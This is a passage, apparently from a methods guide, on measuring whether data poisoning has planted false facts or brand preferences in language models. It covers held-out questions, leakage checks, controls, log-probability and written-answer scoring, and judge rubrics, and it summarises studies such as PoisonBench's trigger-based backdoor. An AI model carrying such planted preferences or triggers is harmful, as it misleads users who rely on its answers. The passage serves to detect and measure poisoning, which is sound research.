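The simplest way to hold questions back is to write one large batch and set aside a random part of it. Zhang and colleagues did this, holding back 10 of the 50 questions GPT-4o wrote about each pair. This keeps any prompt from being both planted and held out, but the held-out questions still closely resemble the planted ones. They have the same author and language, and probably also tend to name both entities. For products, the held-out questions do cover some new attributes, such as roadside assistance or suitability for high-volume printing. For a fact such as the relative height of two mountains, they mostly test new wording.

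The question of which of two mountains is higher can be worded in only a limited number of ways, so a batch of 50 questions is likely to contain several that differ by a single word. Suppose 4 of the 10 held-out questions differ from a planted question by one word, and the treated model has only memorised the planted replies. It gives the false answer on all 4 and, like the clean model, on 5% of the other 6. Its planted-error rate is (4 × 100% + 6 × 5%) / 10, or 43%. This is 38 points higher than the clean model's rate, even though the treated model has learned nothing beyond its planted questions.

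The replies can leak too. In Zhang and colleagues' example about roadside assistance, the planted reply has the form "Citroen offers better … than Renault". If all the planted replies follow this pattern, a model may learn only to start with "Citroen" whenever a question names both companies. It will then prefer a held-out reply with the same pattern, whatever the question is about. To detect this, the tester can include replies in which the favoured company comes last, such as "Renault's roadside assistance is worse than Citroen's".

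### Checking for leakage

Leakage means that a held-out question, or something very close to it, also appears in the planted text. A tester who has the planted text can check for leakage in stages, starting with the method that takes the least work.

The tester first searches for exact copies. Before comparing the questions, the tester converts them to lower case, removes punctuation and replaces names with placeholders. This makes "Is HP more reliable than Epson?" and "Is Citroen more reliable than Renault?" identical, so the search also finds templates that the author reused for several pairs.

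To find near-duplicates, the tester can compare the sets of words in two questions with a measure called Jaccard similarity:

similarity = number of words in both questions / number of different words in either question

Leaving out the mountain names A and B, the planted question "Which mountain is higher, A or B?" and the held-out question "Which mountain is taller, B or A?" share four of their six distinct words, a similarity of 0.67. The question "Which peak rises further above sea level, A or B?" shares only "which" and "or" with the planted one, two of eleven distinct words, for a similarity of 0.18. All three questions ask the same thing, so a search for shared words only catches copied wording.

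Embeddings help with questions that share a meaning but few words. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. No single cut-off suits every embedding model, so the tester should read a sample of question pairs at different similarities to find the level at which real duplicates begin.

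Embeddings can also miss differences in meaning. A question about which of two mountains is higher and one about which is lower can get very similar vectors, although the correct answers are opposite. Alber and colleagues had a related problem when they used embeddings to check medical statements. They had to add a separate step for negative claims, such as that aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke, because the embedding models tended to match them wrongly.

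The tester should delete held-out questions that exactly copy planted ones, but not every similar question. All questions about one pair are somewhat similar, and those that test new wording are close to the planted text by design. The tester can record how similar each held-out question is to the nearest planted one, divide the questions into three bands by similarity and calculate the shift in each. If the shift is 40 points in the most similar band and 2 points in the other two, the model has mostly memorised its planted questions. If the shift is about 20 points in all three, memorised wording cannot be the main cause.

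Even with these searches, one author wrote everything, so it is better to have another person or a different model write the more distant questions, using the claim and the list of distances but never seeing the planted text. Two language models may still have similar habits because they learned from much of the same writing. It also helps to add a few questions from people who would really ask them, such as shoppers comparing printers.

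People should also check what a model writes. Dutta and colleagues removed exact and semantic duplicates from the questions they collected, had one model write the alternative wordings and false answers, and had a separate verifier check them. Two authors then reviewed 690 of the items without seeing how the tested models had answered. Only 457 passed, so about a third of the items failed after an automatic check had approved them. The two reviewers agreed in almost 99% of cases about whether the new wordings preserved the meaning. Among the criteria that decided whether an item passed, they disagreed most often about whether the question had a single clear answer. If it doesn't, the supposedly false answer may be defensible, which makes a planted-error rate hard to interpret.

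Finally, the tester should hold back part of the question set. Trying out questions almost always leads to changes in the wording or the scoring rules, and it is tempting to keep the changes that make the effect look larger. If the tester makes these changes using a small pilot set and opens the rest only after finalizing the rules, the final result can't reflect such choices.

### Control questions

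Control questions help determine whether a treated model that gives the false answer at every distance has learned the planted claim or something much broader. In Zhang and colleagues' factual dialogues, every planted reply was false, so a model could have learned a general rule of naming the smaller, lighter or later of two things. It would then get Mont Blanc wrong, along with comparisons that nobody planted.

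The simplest controls are questions about unrelated entities, such as whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount Fuji, or which of two camera makers to choose. The treated and clean models should answer these equally well. TechSpot reports that Alber and colleagues' treated models also produced more harmful text about medical subjects that the planted articles had not targeted.

Questions about related true facts show how narrowly the planted falsehood has affected the model. Mont Blanc is in the Alps and Mount Everest is in the Himalayas, whatever the planted text claims about their heights. K2 is less suitable as a control because it is higher than Mont Blanc, and a model that believes the planted claim should get that comparison wrong. The error would then follow from the falsehood rather than being a side effect. Before using any related fact as a control, the tester has to check whether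 the falsehood implies a different answer.

Sometimes the planted claim doesn't determine how a model's other beliefs will change. A text that ranks California above Texas in size could make a model overestimate California or underestimate Texas. The treated model of Zhang and colleagues underestimated Texas so much that it would rank below Montana. Asking whether Texas or Montana is larger would show whether the error had spread to a comparison the planted text never mentioned.

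Scoring such neighbours separately goes back to research on model editing, which changes single facts in a trained model by adjusting its parameters directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a benchmark of almost 22,000 records that each replace a true fact with a false one. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. A direct prompt asks the model to complete a sentence about where the tower is, and a paraphrased prompt does so in other words. The score for each type of prompt is the share of records on which the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the original. A neighbouring prompt concerns another subject with the same original answer, such as the Louvre, and the model succeeds if it still gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome". An edit that moved every Parisian landmark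 to Rome would score very well on the direct and paraphrased prompts but very badly on the neighbouring ones.

More recent work has looked for what such scores miss. O'Neill and colleagues contrast their five kinds of question with other editing benchmarks, which score recall and paraphrase. CounterFact does this with its direct and paraphrased prompts, and its neighbouring prompts test whether an edit spread too far. None of these three scores measures whether the model can apply the edit, so a model that could only recite that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would score the same as one that would send a tourist there. O'Neill and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Holmov and colleagues, who reversed more than 70% of edits made with two well-known methods by masking less than 10% of the edited parameters. In many cases, then, the edit had hidden the old fact without removing it from the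 model.

The last kind of control is a question to which the target is the better answer. For the planted falsehood, this could be whether Mont Blanc or the Matterhorn is higher, where Mont Blanc is correct. If a clean model does badly on such questions, either the questions are flawed or the model lacks the general ability to answer them. A treated model can do well on them even if the planted text has affected it, because it may name Mont Blanc every time.

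For products, the tester can create a right answer by putting the evidence in the question. One version might give the cost per page as 4 cents for an HP printer and 9 cents for an Epson and ask which is cheaper to run, while a second version swaps the prices. An unbiased model should choose HP in the first version and Epson in the second. If a treated model chooses HP in both, the planted preference is strong enough to override the prices in the question. If it follows the prices both times but recommends HP whenever the question contains no evidence, the preference acts more like a default, and a shopper who supplies the relevant facts can still get a sound answer.

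## Scoring by the probability of two prepared answers

To score a model's response to a question, the tester can prepare two answers, one favouring the target and one favouring the alternative, and compare the probabilities the model gives them. Zhang and colleagues scored all their product and factual comparisons this way. The method involves no random sampling, and nobody has to read any output, but it requires log-probabilities. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that many commercial interfaces do not provide these.

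### The procedure

1. Format the question as the model expects it. An aligned model has learned from conversations with special markers between the turns, so the prompt should end with the marker that opens the assistant's reply.
2. Append the first prepared answer, such as "HP makes more reliable printers than Epson."
3. Run the model once over the whole text. At every position it produces a log-probability for each possible next token, including the one that actually follows.
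4. Add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, leaving out those of the question.
5. Do the same with the second answer, and subtract its total from the first.

The result is the log-likelihood difference:

d = log P(y_T | x) − log P(y_A | x)

Here x is the formatted prompt, y_T is the prepared answer that favours the target, and y_A is the one that favours the alternative. Each log P(y | x) is the sum from step 4. If d is above zero, the model favours the target. The odds of the target answer against the alternative are e^d.

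The sum can be wrong for two reasons. First, tokenisers sometimes merge characters across the boundary between the prompt and the answer, so the tokens of the joined text may differ from those of the two parts. Biderman and colleagues avoid most such cases by moving any space at the end of the prompt to the start of the answer. Second, the tester may leave out the marker that ends the assistant's turn. If the prepared answer is just "HP", the sum then measures the probability that a reply begins with "HP", which includes replies such as "HP and Epson both make good printers".

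### Yes/no and graded scores

Suppose a clean model gives the HP answer a log-probability of −14.2 and the Epson answer −13.5. The difference is −0.7, so it favours Epson. The treated model gives HP −12.9 and Epson −13.6, a difference of +0.7, so it favours HP. The odds of HP against Epson have risen from e^−0.7, or about 0.5, to e^0.7, or about 2, which is an increase by a factor of e^1.4, or about 4.

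On a second question, the difference moves from −3.0 to −0.5. This larger change multiplies the odds by about 12, but both models still give Epson the higher probability. A yes/no score, which only records whether d is above zero, shows a reversal on the first question and no change on the second.

There are two common ways to keep the information that the yes/no score discards. The tester can average the differences themselves, or convert each one into a probability:

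p = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

This is the probability the target answer would have if the two prepared answers were the only ones possible. The table adds a third question, on which the clean model strongly favours Epson.

| Question | Clean difference | Treated difference | Yes/no score | Probability of the HP answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.7 | +0.7 | Epson, then HP | 33%, then 67% |
| Second | −3.0 | −0.5 | Epson both times | 5%, then 38% |
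| Third | −10.0 | −5.0 | Epson both times | 0.005%, then 0.7% |

The third question has the largest change in the difference, but its probability barely changes because p flattens out near 0% and 100%. This is reasonable if the tester wants to know which answer the model would choose, but a drawback if they want early warning that the model's preference for a well-known fact is weakening.

The average difference has the opposite weakness, because one extreme value can dominate it. If nine questions have a difference of −0.5 and a tenth has +15, the average is about +1, although the model favours Epson on nine of the ten. The average probability for the same questions is 44%, and the yes/no score is 10%. A median difference would also resist the extreme value.

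How much a graded score helps depends on the model. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared scoring methods on 26 base models of 2 billion parameters, using 80 tasks in four languages. They looked for scores that rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. The probability of the correct answer did better in 93% of its comparisons with other metrics, and yes/no accuracy did better in 6%. For three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 63% and 37%. A small model can assign more and more probability to the correct answer long before that answer becomes its most probable one, and accuracy doesn't measure this improvement.

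These were base models, and tracking progress on benchmarks is a different task from detecting a planted preference. The winning metric also uses the probability of one answer without comparing it to the other, which would be a poor choice here. If planted dialogues teach a model the sentence pattern "X makes more reliable printers than Y", both prepared answers become more probable. The log-probability might rise from −14.2 to −11.2 for the HP answer and from −13.5 to −10.5 for the other. The HP answer is then 20 times as probable as before, but the difference between the two log-probabilities is still −0.7, so the preference has not changed.

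Zhang and colleagues reported only the share of cases in which the target answer was more probable. This share matches the definition of the preference rate and is easy to understand. But a small shift in it could mean that the probabilities hardly changed, or that they changed a lot but left the target answer slightly less probable than the other. Readers can tell which happened if the tester also reports the median difference and the average probability for both the clean and the treated model.

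### Swapping the names

The two prepared answers should differ only in which side they favour. Zhang and colleagues came close to this by swapping the names within a sentence, as in "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" and "Epson makes more ink-efficient printers than HP". Both sentences use the same words, so they have the same number of characters and the same style.

Swapping also makes awkward wording in the prepared answers fairly harmless. For a question about whether Newton or Feynman did his work earlier, the answers used the odd phrase "set advancements earlier than". Few models would write this, but it lowers the probability of both answers by roughly the same amount, so subtraction removes most of the effect.

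The two sentences can still differ in some ways. Isaac Newton appears in far more text than Richard Feynman, so a model may be more likely to begin a sentence with his name, whatever the question. A tokeniser may also keep "HP" whole but split "Epson" in two, and it may split a name differently at the start of a reply than after a space. The token counts will usually be equal or nearly so, because both sentences contain both names.

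The order of the names matters more, because a model may have learned only to open with the target's name. The tester can separate this habit from a real preference with a second pair of answers in which the favoured name comes last: "Epson makes less reliable printers than HP" and "HP makes less reliable printers than Epson". If d₁ is the difference for the first pair and d₂ for the second, always with the HP-favouring answer first in the subtraction, then

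preference = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

opening-name effect = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

With d₁ = +1.5 and d₂ = −1.1, the preference is only +0.2 and the opening-name effect is 1.3, so nearly all of the apparent support for HP came from the position of its name. The calculation assumes that the two effects add and that the model handles "less reliable" as well as it handles "more reliable", which small models may not. The order of the names in the question can also matter, so half of the questions should name HP first and half Epson.

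Zhang and colleagues do not report a control for name order or name frequency. Comparing treated with clean models removes any bias that both share, at least from the average difference, but not a tendency that the planted text created, such as opening with the target's name.

One proposed correction for frequent names and phrases subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question:

corrected score = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x₀)

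Here x₀ is a neutral text such as "Answer:". *Surface Form Competition* (2021) recommended a score of this type, known as pointwise mutual information, because probability is split among different wordings of a correct answer, and the listed wording may score lower than a wrong answer for that reason alone. However, this correction can hide a planted preference. Suppose the planted text makes a model more likely to praise HP in any context, raising the log-probability of the HP answer by 2 both after the question and after "Answer:". The two increases cancel, so the corrected score shows no shift. Comparing the uncorrected difference with that of a clean model would reveal the shift.

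### Answers of unequal length

Many factual questions have no swapped version. The prepared answers to "What is the highest mountain on Earth?" are "Mont Blanc" and "Mount Everest", which may have different numbers of tokens. Every token adds a log-probability of zero or less, so extra tokens can never raise an answer's sum. Biderman and colleagues warn that the shortest answer may often get the highest sum. If one prepared answer is "HP" and the other is "Epson, because its ink costs less", the second has five more words, so the model will probably seem to favour HP.

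The usual remedy is to divide each sum by the answer's length, but this can favor a longer answer just because some of its tokens are predictable. Suppose the answers are "HP", with a log-probability of −1.5, and "Seiko Epson Corporation", whose three tokens have −3.0, −0.1 and −0.2. The sums are −1.5 and −3.3, so the model is six times as likely to write "HP". But the averages per token are −1.5 and −1.1, so the Epson answer scores higher. Once the model has written "Seiko", the next two tokens are very likely, and they raise the average without adding any support for Epson.

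The unit of length also affects the score. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) notes that two models can give every text the same probability and still have different per-token scores if they split text differently. Dividing by the number of bytes or characters instead of tokens avoids this. A treated model and its clean control normally share a tokeniser, so the problem arises mainly when a tester compares unrelated models.

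Benchmark studies have not found one correction that works everywhere. Qian and colleagues found that dividing by character count won only 55% of its comparisons at 2 billion parameters. In *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, dividing by length unexpectedly lowered accuracy for most models when the answers differed slightly in length. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses raw sums for one test, character lengths for five others and pointwise mutual information for three more. It follows *OLMES* (2024), an evaluation standard whose developers compared the corrections on each dataset, largely by the resulting scores. Comparing scores makes sense when a question has a correct answer and a better score suggests better measurement. The choice between HP and Epson has no correct answer, and a tester who tries several corrections and keeps the one with the largest shift will exaggerate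 the effect.

Scoring choices can reverse a result. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models with two setups that differed in the metric, the length correction and several other choices, and the two rankings were largely opposite. The tester should therefore use the pilot set to settle both the scoring rule and the wording of the questions.

Unequal answer lengths distort the change in the average difference less than they distort the yes/no score. If an explanation attached to the HP answer lowers its log-probability by 8 in both models, that penalty cancels when the tester subtracts the clean model's difference from the treated model's. But it may leave d so far below zero on every question that a real change of 1.4 produces no yes scores. The penalty does not cancel if one model writes long answers more readily than the other.

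It is better to avoid differences in length when writing the answers. For yes/no questions, "yes" and "no" are usually one token each, and *OLMES* applies no length correction to them. Another option is to list both answers in the question as A and B and compare the probabilities of the two letters. This removes the length difference but works only if the model can answer in that format. Biderman and colleagues tested several base models on a set of science questions both ways. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 50.1% with full answers to 72.4% with letters, while GPT-NeoX-20B's fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, close to guessing. A treated model that handled letters as poorly as GPT-NeoX-20B could have a strong preference that its choice of letters would not reveal.

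### Planted facts in Qwen2.5 models

Churina and colleagues applied the log-likelihood difference to planted facts and also recorded what their models wrote, so their study shows how the two kinds of score can be confused. The full dataset in the February 2026 version covers 212 entities, of which they used a varied subset of 52 to limit training costs. They presented the true and false claims as social media posts, encyclopaedia entries, news reports, forum posts and academic prose. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on these texts for about 12,000 steps, or at most 12 million tokens. The poison ratio, the share of these texts that were false, was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0.

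The researchers sorted written answers into correct, planted and ambiguous, using ambiguous for anything that matched neither candidate. For the prepared answers, they reversed the formula above and calculated true minus planted, so a negative value favours the falsehood. This score has only two outcomes, true or planted. In the 3-billion-parameter model, they also compared the first token of each answer at every layer. The table shows their results for written answers and the first-token differences at the last layer.

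| Poison ratio | Planted answers in written output, all sizes | Average first-token difference, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 0.5 | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 0.9 | Over 55% | −4.5 |
| 1.0 | Over 55% | −7.3 |

The highest planted rate was about 64%, in the 7-billion-parameter model. Typically, 25% to 35% of outputs were ambiguous, whatever the ratio. The percentages must come from written output, because comparing two probabilities cannot give an ambiguous result. An appendix supports this reading by listing 28% of final answers as ambiguous at a ratio of 0.1, with 64% correct and 8% planted. Churina and colleagues call the percentages "poisoned preference rates", which could wrongly suggest that they come from comparing probabilities. The abstract is also misleading where it attributes the rate of over 55% to ratios from 50% to 100%, since the rate at 50% was only about half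 that.

These percentages cannot be converted into a yes/no score. If 40% of the written answers are correct, 30% planted and 30% ambiguous, a forced choice between two prepared answers could give a planted rate anywhere from 30% to 60%, assuming every clear answer stays on the same side. Some clear answers might switch sides, because the prepared answer to which a model assigns the higher probability can differ from the answer it writes.

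Ambiguous outputs also do not always mean that the model is undecided. Before the further training, one model answered "puck" to the direct question about hockey. But it answered "no" when asked whether a puck is the object in question, picked "hockey stick" from a list that did not include it, and returned "The answer is 42" when asked for structured output. The paper therefore overstates the model's consistency when it says the model answered "puck" across formats. After the training, the model responded to the request for structured output with "done and dusted. Time to celebrate." An advantage of the method is that it can still score prepared answers when a model writes like this.

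The first-token figures are differences between logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For two tokens at the same position, subtracting logits gives the same result as subtracting log-probabilities, so an average of −7.3 corresponds to odds of about 1,500 to 1 for the falsehood. But the figures for individual facts varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6 and a median of −9.75. At a ratio of 0.1, the average was positive even though the model gave the planted answer on a minority of facts, which a tester who saw only the average would have missed.

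Graded scores also help assess the paper's claim that beliefs flip abruptly. A yes/no score can jump even if the model changes steadily. If the difference falls from 3.5 to 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 over five checkpoints, the yes/no score stays the same for the first four and flips at the fifth. Many facts with similar starting values would flip together. For the 3B model trained only on false texts, however, most of the change did come early. The average first-token difference fell from about +0.5 at step 100 to −4.8 at step 1,161, and then only to −7.3 by step 11,610. At a ratio of 0.5, the average difference was −0.6 halfway through and −1.5 at the end, which looks more gradual.

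Summing the log-probabilities of all answer tokens gives the log-probability of each complete answer, but it still penalizes longer answers. Churina and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that the sum ensures "comparability across answers of different lengths". The error probably did little harm in this study, because the paper describes only a small number of answers as having more than one token, and one-token answers need no length correction.

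For those longer answers, the paper reports that the first token and the whole answer favour the same side. This is hard to reconcile with some of the number questions. The true and planted years for the end of the First World War are 1918 and 1922, and the atomic numbers for gold are 79 and 78. If a tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, both answers in each pair start with the same token, and the first-token difference is exactly zero whatever the model has learned. The full sum is safer for any pair of answers that begin alike, because the shared opening tokens cancel and the difference depends only on the tokens that follow.

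The paper does not describe keeping any questions out of the planted material or running SFT or DPO after the further training. The model may therefore have memorised some of the planted answers along with their questions, and the percentages may not carry over to held-out prompts or to a model that is later given alignment training.

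## Scoring the answers a model writes

A comparison of two prepared answers always produces a winner, even if an aligned model would write neither. A model asked about HP and Epson printers may recommend a Brother or ask how much the user prints. To learn what users read, the tester has to let the model write its own reply and then classify the text.

### How often the two scores disagree

The gap between first-token probabilities and written answers was already large in the chat models of 2024. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six of them 414 multiple-choice survey questions on public issues, ten times each with the options in a different order. They compared the letter most probable as the first token of the reply with the option the model chose in writing. The two differed in as many as 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B Chat, and in 13.3% for Llama 2 70B Chat.

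Refusals explain part of this, since the 7-billion-parameter model refused about half of the questions. A model may also open with "Sure", in which case the probabilities of the letters at that position poorly predict the answer that follows. Small details of the prompt also had a large effect. When the instructions contained a sample question that ended in "Answer: C", the 70-billion-parameter model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

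Wang and colleagues tested only first tokens, while Zhang and colleagues compared whole sentences about HP and Epson, so the 66.2% does not carry over to Zhang and colleagues' study. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test in *Agree to Disagree?*, which studied whether models refer to people with the right pronouns. They checked which of several sentences, identical except for the pronoun, a model assigned the highest probability. They also let the model continue the text freely and checked which pronoun it wrote. Across six models, the two methods disagreed on 20.2% of items.

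Agreement between the two methods depended on where the sentences came from. On one set written by researchers, the correlation was close to zero, ranging from −0.05 to 0.18. When Subramonian and colleagues built the sentences from text that the models had written, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Some of the near-zero values arise because the models got almost every item right by one method, which leaves little variation to correlate. Still, the result suggests a way to improve prepared answers. The tester can collect the clean model's replies to pilot questions, swap the brand names to make pairs, and use those instead of sentences that no model would produce.

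More recent models also have this problem, though a mistake in the set-up can cause it. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions. Two methods that read the model's written answer gave 77.2% and 75.2%, and comparing option probabilities after a plain-text prompt gave 75.8%. Comparing the probabilities of the letters at the start of a chat reply gave 21.1%, because the model did not reliably put its letter there. A similar comparison produced a gap of 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 points for Mistral 7B. These measurements come from one author, but they show why a tester should read a few dozen replies before trusting any probability score.

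Probabilities remain useful because, as *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) points out, they are repeatable and don't require extracting an answer from conversational text. It is therefore worth reporting both scores when the tester can get them. If they disagree, the written answers are the better guide to the effect on users.

### Forced choices and the order of the options

There are three common ways to get a preference out of written text.

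| Method | Example question | What counts for HP | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which brand is more reliable, HP or Epson? Answer with one name. | The reply "HP" | The order of the names matters, and the model cannot hedge |
| Open question | Which printer should I buy for a home office? | A reply that recommends HP | Somebody has to interpret the reply, which may recommend a third brand |
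| Mention count | Any question that does not name HP | A reply that contains "HP" | Criticism counts as much as praise |

A forced choice is the easiest to score, but many models favour the option that comes first, or the one that comes last. Suppose a treated model picks HP on 80% of prompts when HP comes first and on 40% when it comes second. The balanced rate is the average of the two:

balanced rate = (80% + 40%) / 2 = 60%

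Giving the clean model the same questions removes the order effect only if order affects both models equally. Suppose the clean model picks HP on 60% of prompts when HP is listed first and 40% when it is listed second, an average of 50% across both orders. If a tester who always lists HP first finds a shift of 20 points, and one who always lists it second finds none, the average shift is 10 points.

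A model with no stable preference can have the same balanced rate as a model with firm ones. A model that always picks the first name scores exactly 50%, and so does one that firmly prefers HP on half of the prompts and Epson on the other half. The tester should therefore also report how often the model picks the same brand in both orders. This share can't be calculated from the rates for the two orders alone. If a model gives one fixed answer per prompt and order, and picks HP 80% of the time in one order and 40% in the other, the share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

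Written answers tend to be more stable than first-token probabilities when the options change. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports this for instruction-tuned models, except those whose first token and written answer usually agreed. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open models. It asked each question in four versions, with the options in original or reversed order and with or without index letters, and measured agreement between the versions with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

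| Method | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Written choice restricted to the listed options | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free reply, classified afterwards | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

For large models, a forced choice was nearly as stable as a free reply, so it is a reasonable method if the tester balances the order of the options. For the smallest models, neither kind of written answer was stable, which matters because many poisoning experiments use models of about a billion parameters. However, Ahnert and colleagues asked the models to predict how particular people would answer, so the figures describe the stability of those predictions, not of a model's own preferences.

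### Sampling answers to an open question

An open question avoids the order effect because it lists no options, and the replies can still be short. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) measured a preference by asking for a favourite animal in one word. They first instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out everything except numbers, they trained a copy of the original model on the sequences. They then asked the trained copy the question in 50 wordings and sampled many answers to each.

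GPT-4.1 nano answered "owl" about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, a shift of roughly 48 points. The researchers also trained a control on number sequences from a model that had no instruction about owls, and its preference for owls did not rise in the same way. Training on numbers therefore cannot explain the shift by itself, because the shift depended on which model wrote them.

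The low starting rate is typical of open questions, because a model that can name any animal spreads its answers over many of them. The rate therefore has more room to rise than it does when the model chooses between two brands, so shifts on the two kinds of question are not directly comparable.

The way answers are sampled also affects whether a test detects a shift. Many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. Suppose the probability of "Epson" as a one-word answer falls from 60% to 50%, while that of "HP" rises from 30% to 45%. Greedy decoding gives "Epson" both times and shows no change. If the tester samples 200 answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, about 60 of the clean model's answers and 90 of the treated model's will be "HP". Most chatbots sample their answers, so this method is also closer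 to what users see.

### Counting mentions

A company might be content if a chatbot simply brings up its name more often. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, measured this in 22 models of the time. They took a public collection of conversations for preference training and altered 3% of it. In each altered example they added the sentence "What do you think?" to the user's message as a trigger, and had GPT-4o-mini work one of four entities (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration) into the preferred reply. After DPO training, they calculated

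attack success = mention rate of the treated model with the trigger − mention rate of the clean model

They counted only the first mention in each reply, so a reply that names Tesla five times counts the same as one that names it once. This makes the result a difference between shares of replies, like the preference shift. For a planted preference without a trigger, the tester can use the same formula on ordinary questions.

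The results varied widely by entity. With the same recipe, Llama 2 7B mentioned Starbucks 95 percentage points more often than its clean counterpart did, but Tesla only 4 points more often. Averages over the four entities ranged from 0.7 points for one model to 81.9 for another. A tester who had tried only Tesla on Llama 2 would have concluded that the recipe barely affected the model.

Mention counts are easy to compute, but they do not measure preference. Fu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to include the entity "smoothly and naturally", which does not require praise. "I would buy an HP" and "avoid HP if you print a lot" each add one mention to the count. Counts are useless if the question already names both brands, because nearly every reply will repeat them. Some names also have other meanings, such as "HP" for horsepower. The method works best as a first check on questions that name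 no brand. If mentions of HP rise, the tester can read a sample of them and report how many are recommendations.

### Turning a reply into a label

Simple rules for extracting an answer can make mistakes that change the result. Verma applied three such rules to the same 1,319 replies to school mathematics problems and got scores of 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4% for the model. The lowest score came from a loose rule that sometimes picked up a number from the middle of a calculation. Subramonian and colleagues found that a rule based on the first pronoun in a text missed later errors and sometimes picked up a pronoun for another person. Similarly, a rule that counts the first brand named as the preferred one would score "Epson is popular, but I would buy HP" as a preference for Epson.

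A limit on reply length can be just as damaging. In another of Verma's experiments, Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% on the same mathematics problems with a limit of 256 tokens, which cut off 59% of its replies. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.2%. In another run, the model reasoned before answering, and the reasoning used all 256 tokens on average, leaving no room for an answer. A tester who records such replies as "no preference" will mistake the effect of the limit for caution. If the treated model also writes longer replies than the clean model, the limit will affect it more. Truncated replies need a second attempt with a higher limit.

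### Replies that favour neither side

Even complete replies are often non-committal, and how testers score them can change the size of an effect considerably. Churina and colleagues' models, for instance, gave ambiguous outputs in roughly a quarter to a third of cases.

| Model | True | Planted falsehood | Neither | Planted errors, all replies | Planted errors, committed replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
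| Clean | 150 | 10 | 40 | 5% | 6.25% |
| Treated | 90 | 30 | 80 | 15% | 25% |

The planted-error rate rises by 10 points as a share of all replies, but by almost 19 points as a share of replies that give a definite answer. Both calculations are correct. A user who asks the treated model a question has a 15% chance of reading the falsehood, and a quarter of the users who get a definite answer get the false one.

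The planted-error rate among committed replies, those that take a side, can rise even if the model does not give the falsehood more often. If a treated model gave 50 true answers, 10 false ones and 140 that took no side, its planted-error rate would still be 5% of all replies, but about 17% (10 of 60) of committed replies. The planted text would have made the model less willing to state the truth, which is different from teaching it the falsehood. A tester who reports only committed replies cannot tell these effects apart. Slocum and colleagues leave ambiguous answers out of their calculation, so the same question applies to their rates.

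The best solution is to report the number of replies in all three categories for both models. Readers can then calculate either rate and see that the treated model in the table also gives 60 fewer true answers and 40 more non-committal ones. For open factual questions, the tester should also separate other wrong answers, such as K2, from refusals in the third category, because only the wrong answers count towards the general error rate.

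### Writing a rubric for a judge

Two models and 500 held-out prompts with ten sampled replies each produce 10,000 replies, far more than most teams can read. Testers therefore often use a judge, a language model that classifies another model's answers according to written instructions, or a rubric. A rubric for the question about Mont Blanc and Mount Everest might define four labels:

- A: the reply states or clearly implies that Mont Blanc is higher.
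- B: the reply states or clearly implies that Mount Everest is higher.
- C: the reply takes another position, such as that they are equally high.
- D: the reply refuses, expresses uncertainty without choosing, or never addresses the question.

The labels describe what the reply claims, without mentioning which claim is true or planted. They therefore don't hint at the result the tester hopes to find, and the judge doesn't need the heights of the mountains to choose a label. The tester can swap the meanings of A and B for half of the replies in case the judge tends to choose one letter regardless of the reply.

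Most disputes concern borderline replies, so the rubric should specify in advance how to label them. If a reply reverses its position, the final position could count. If it mentions a claim only to reject it, the claim should not count. "Both are good, but HP has a slight edge" could count as favouring HP, as long as an equally slight preference for Epson counts as favouring Epson. Having the judge quote the words that decided the label also helps, because a person can then check the decision in seconds.

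The judge should not know which model wrote a reply. The tester can remove model names and mix the replies of the treated and clean models in random order. If the judge compares two replies side by side, their positions should be random too. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), a study of how small restrictions on wording affect helpfulness, randomised positions for its judge and gave ten human raters pairs of replies without identifying their source. Style can still reveal which model wrote a reply, so the tester can ask a few people to guess. If they are right much more than half the time, the judge may be able to tell as well.

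A treated model should never score its own replies, because a model that has been given a preference for HP might also classify a balanced reply as a recommendation of HP. Ahnert and colleagues did have each model classify its own free-text answers, but that was reasonable for their purpose.

### Checking the judge against people

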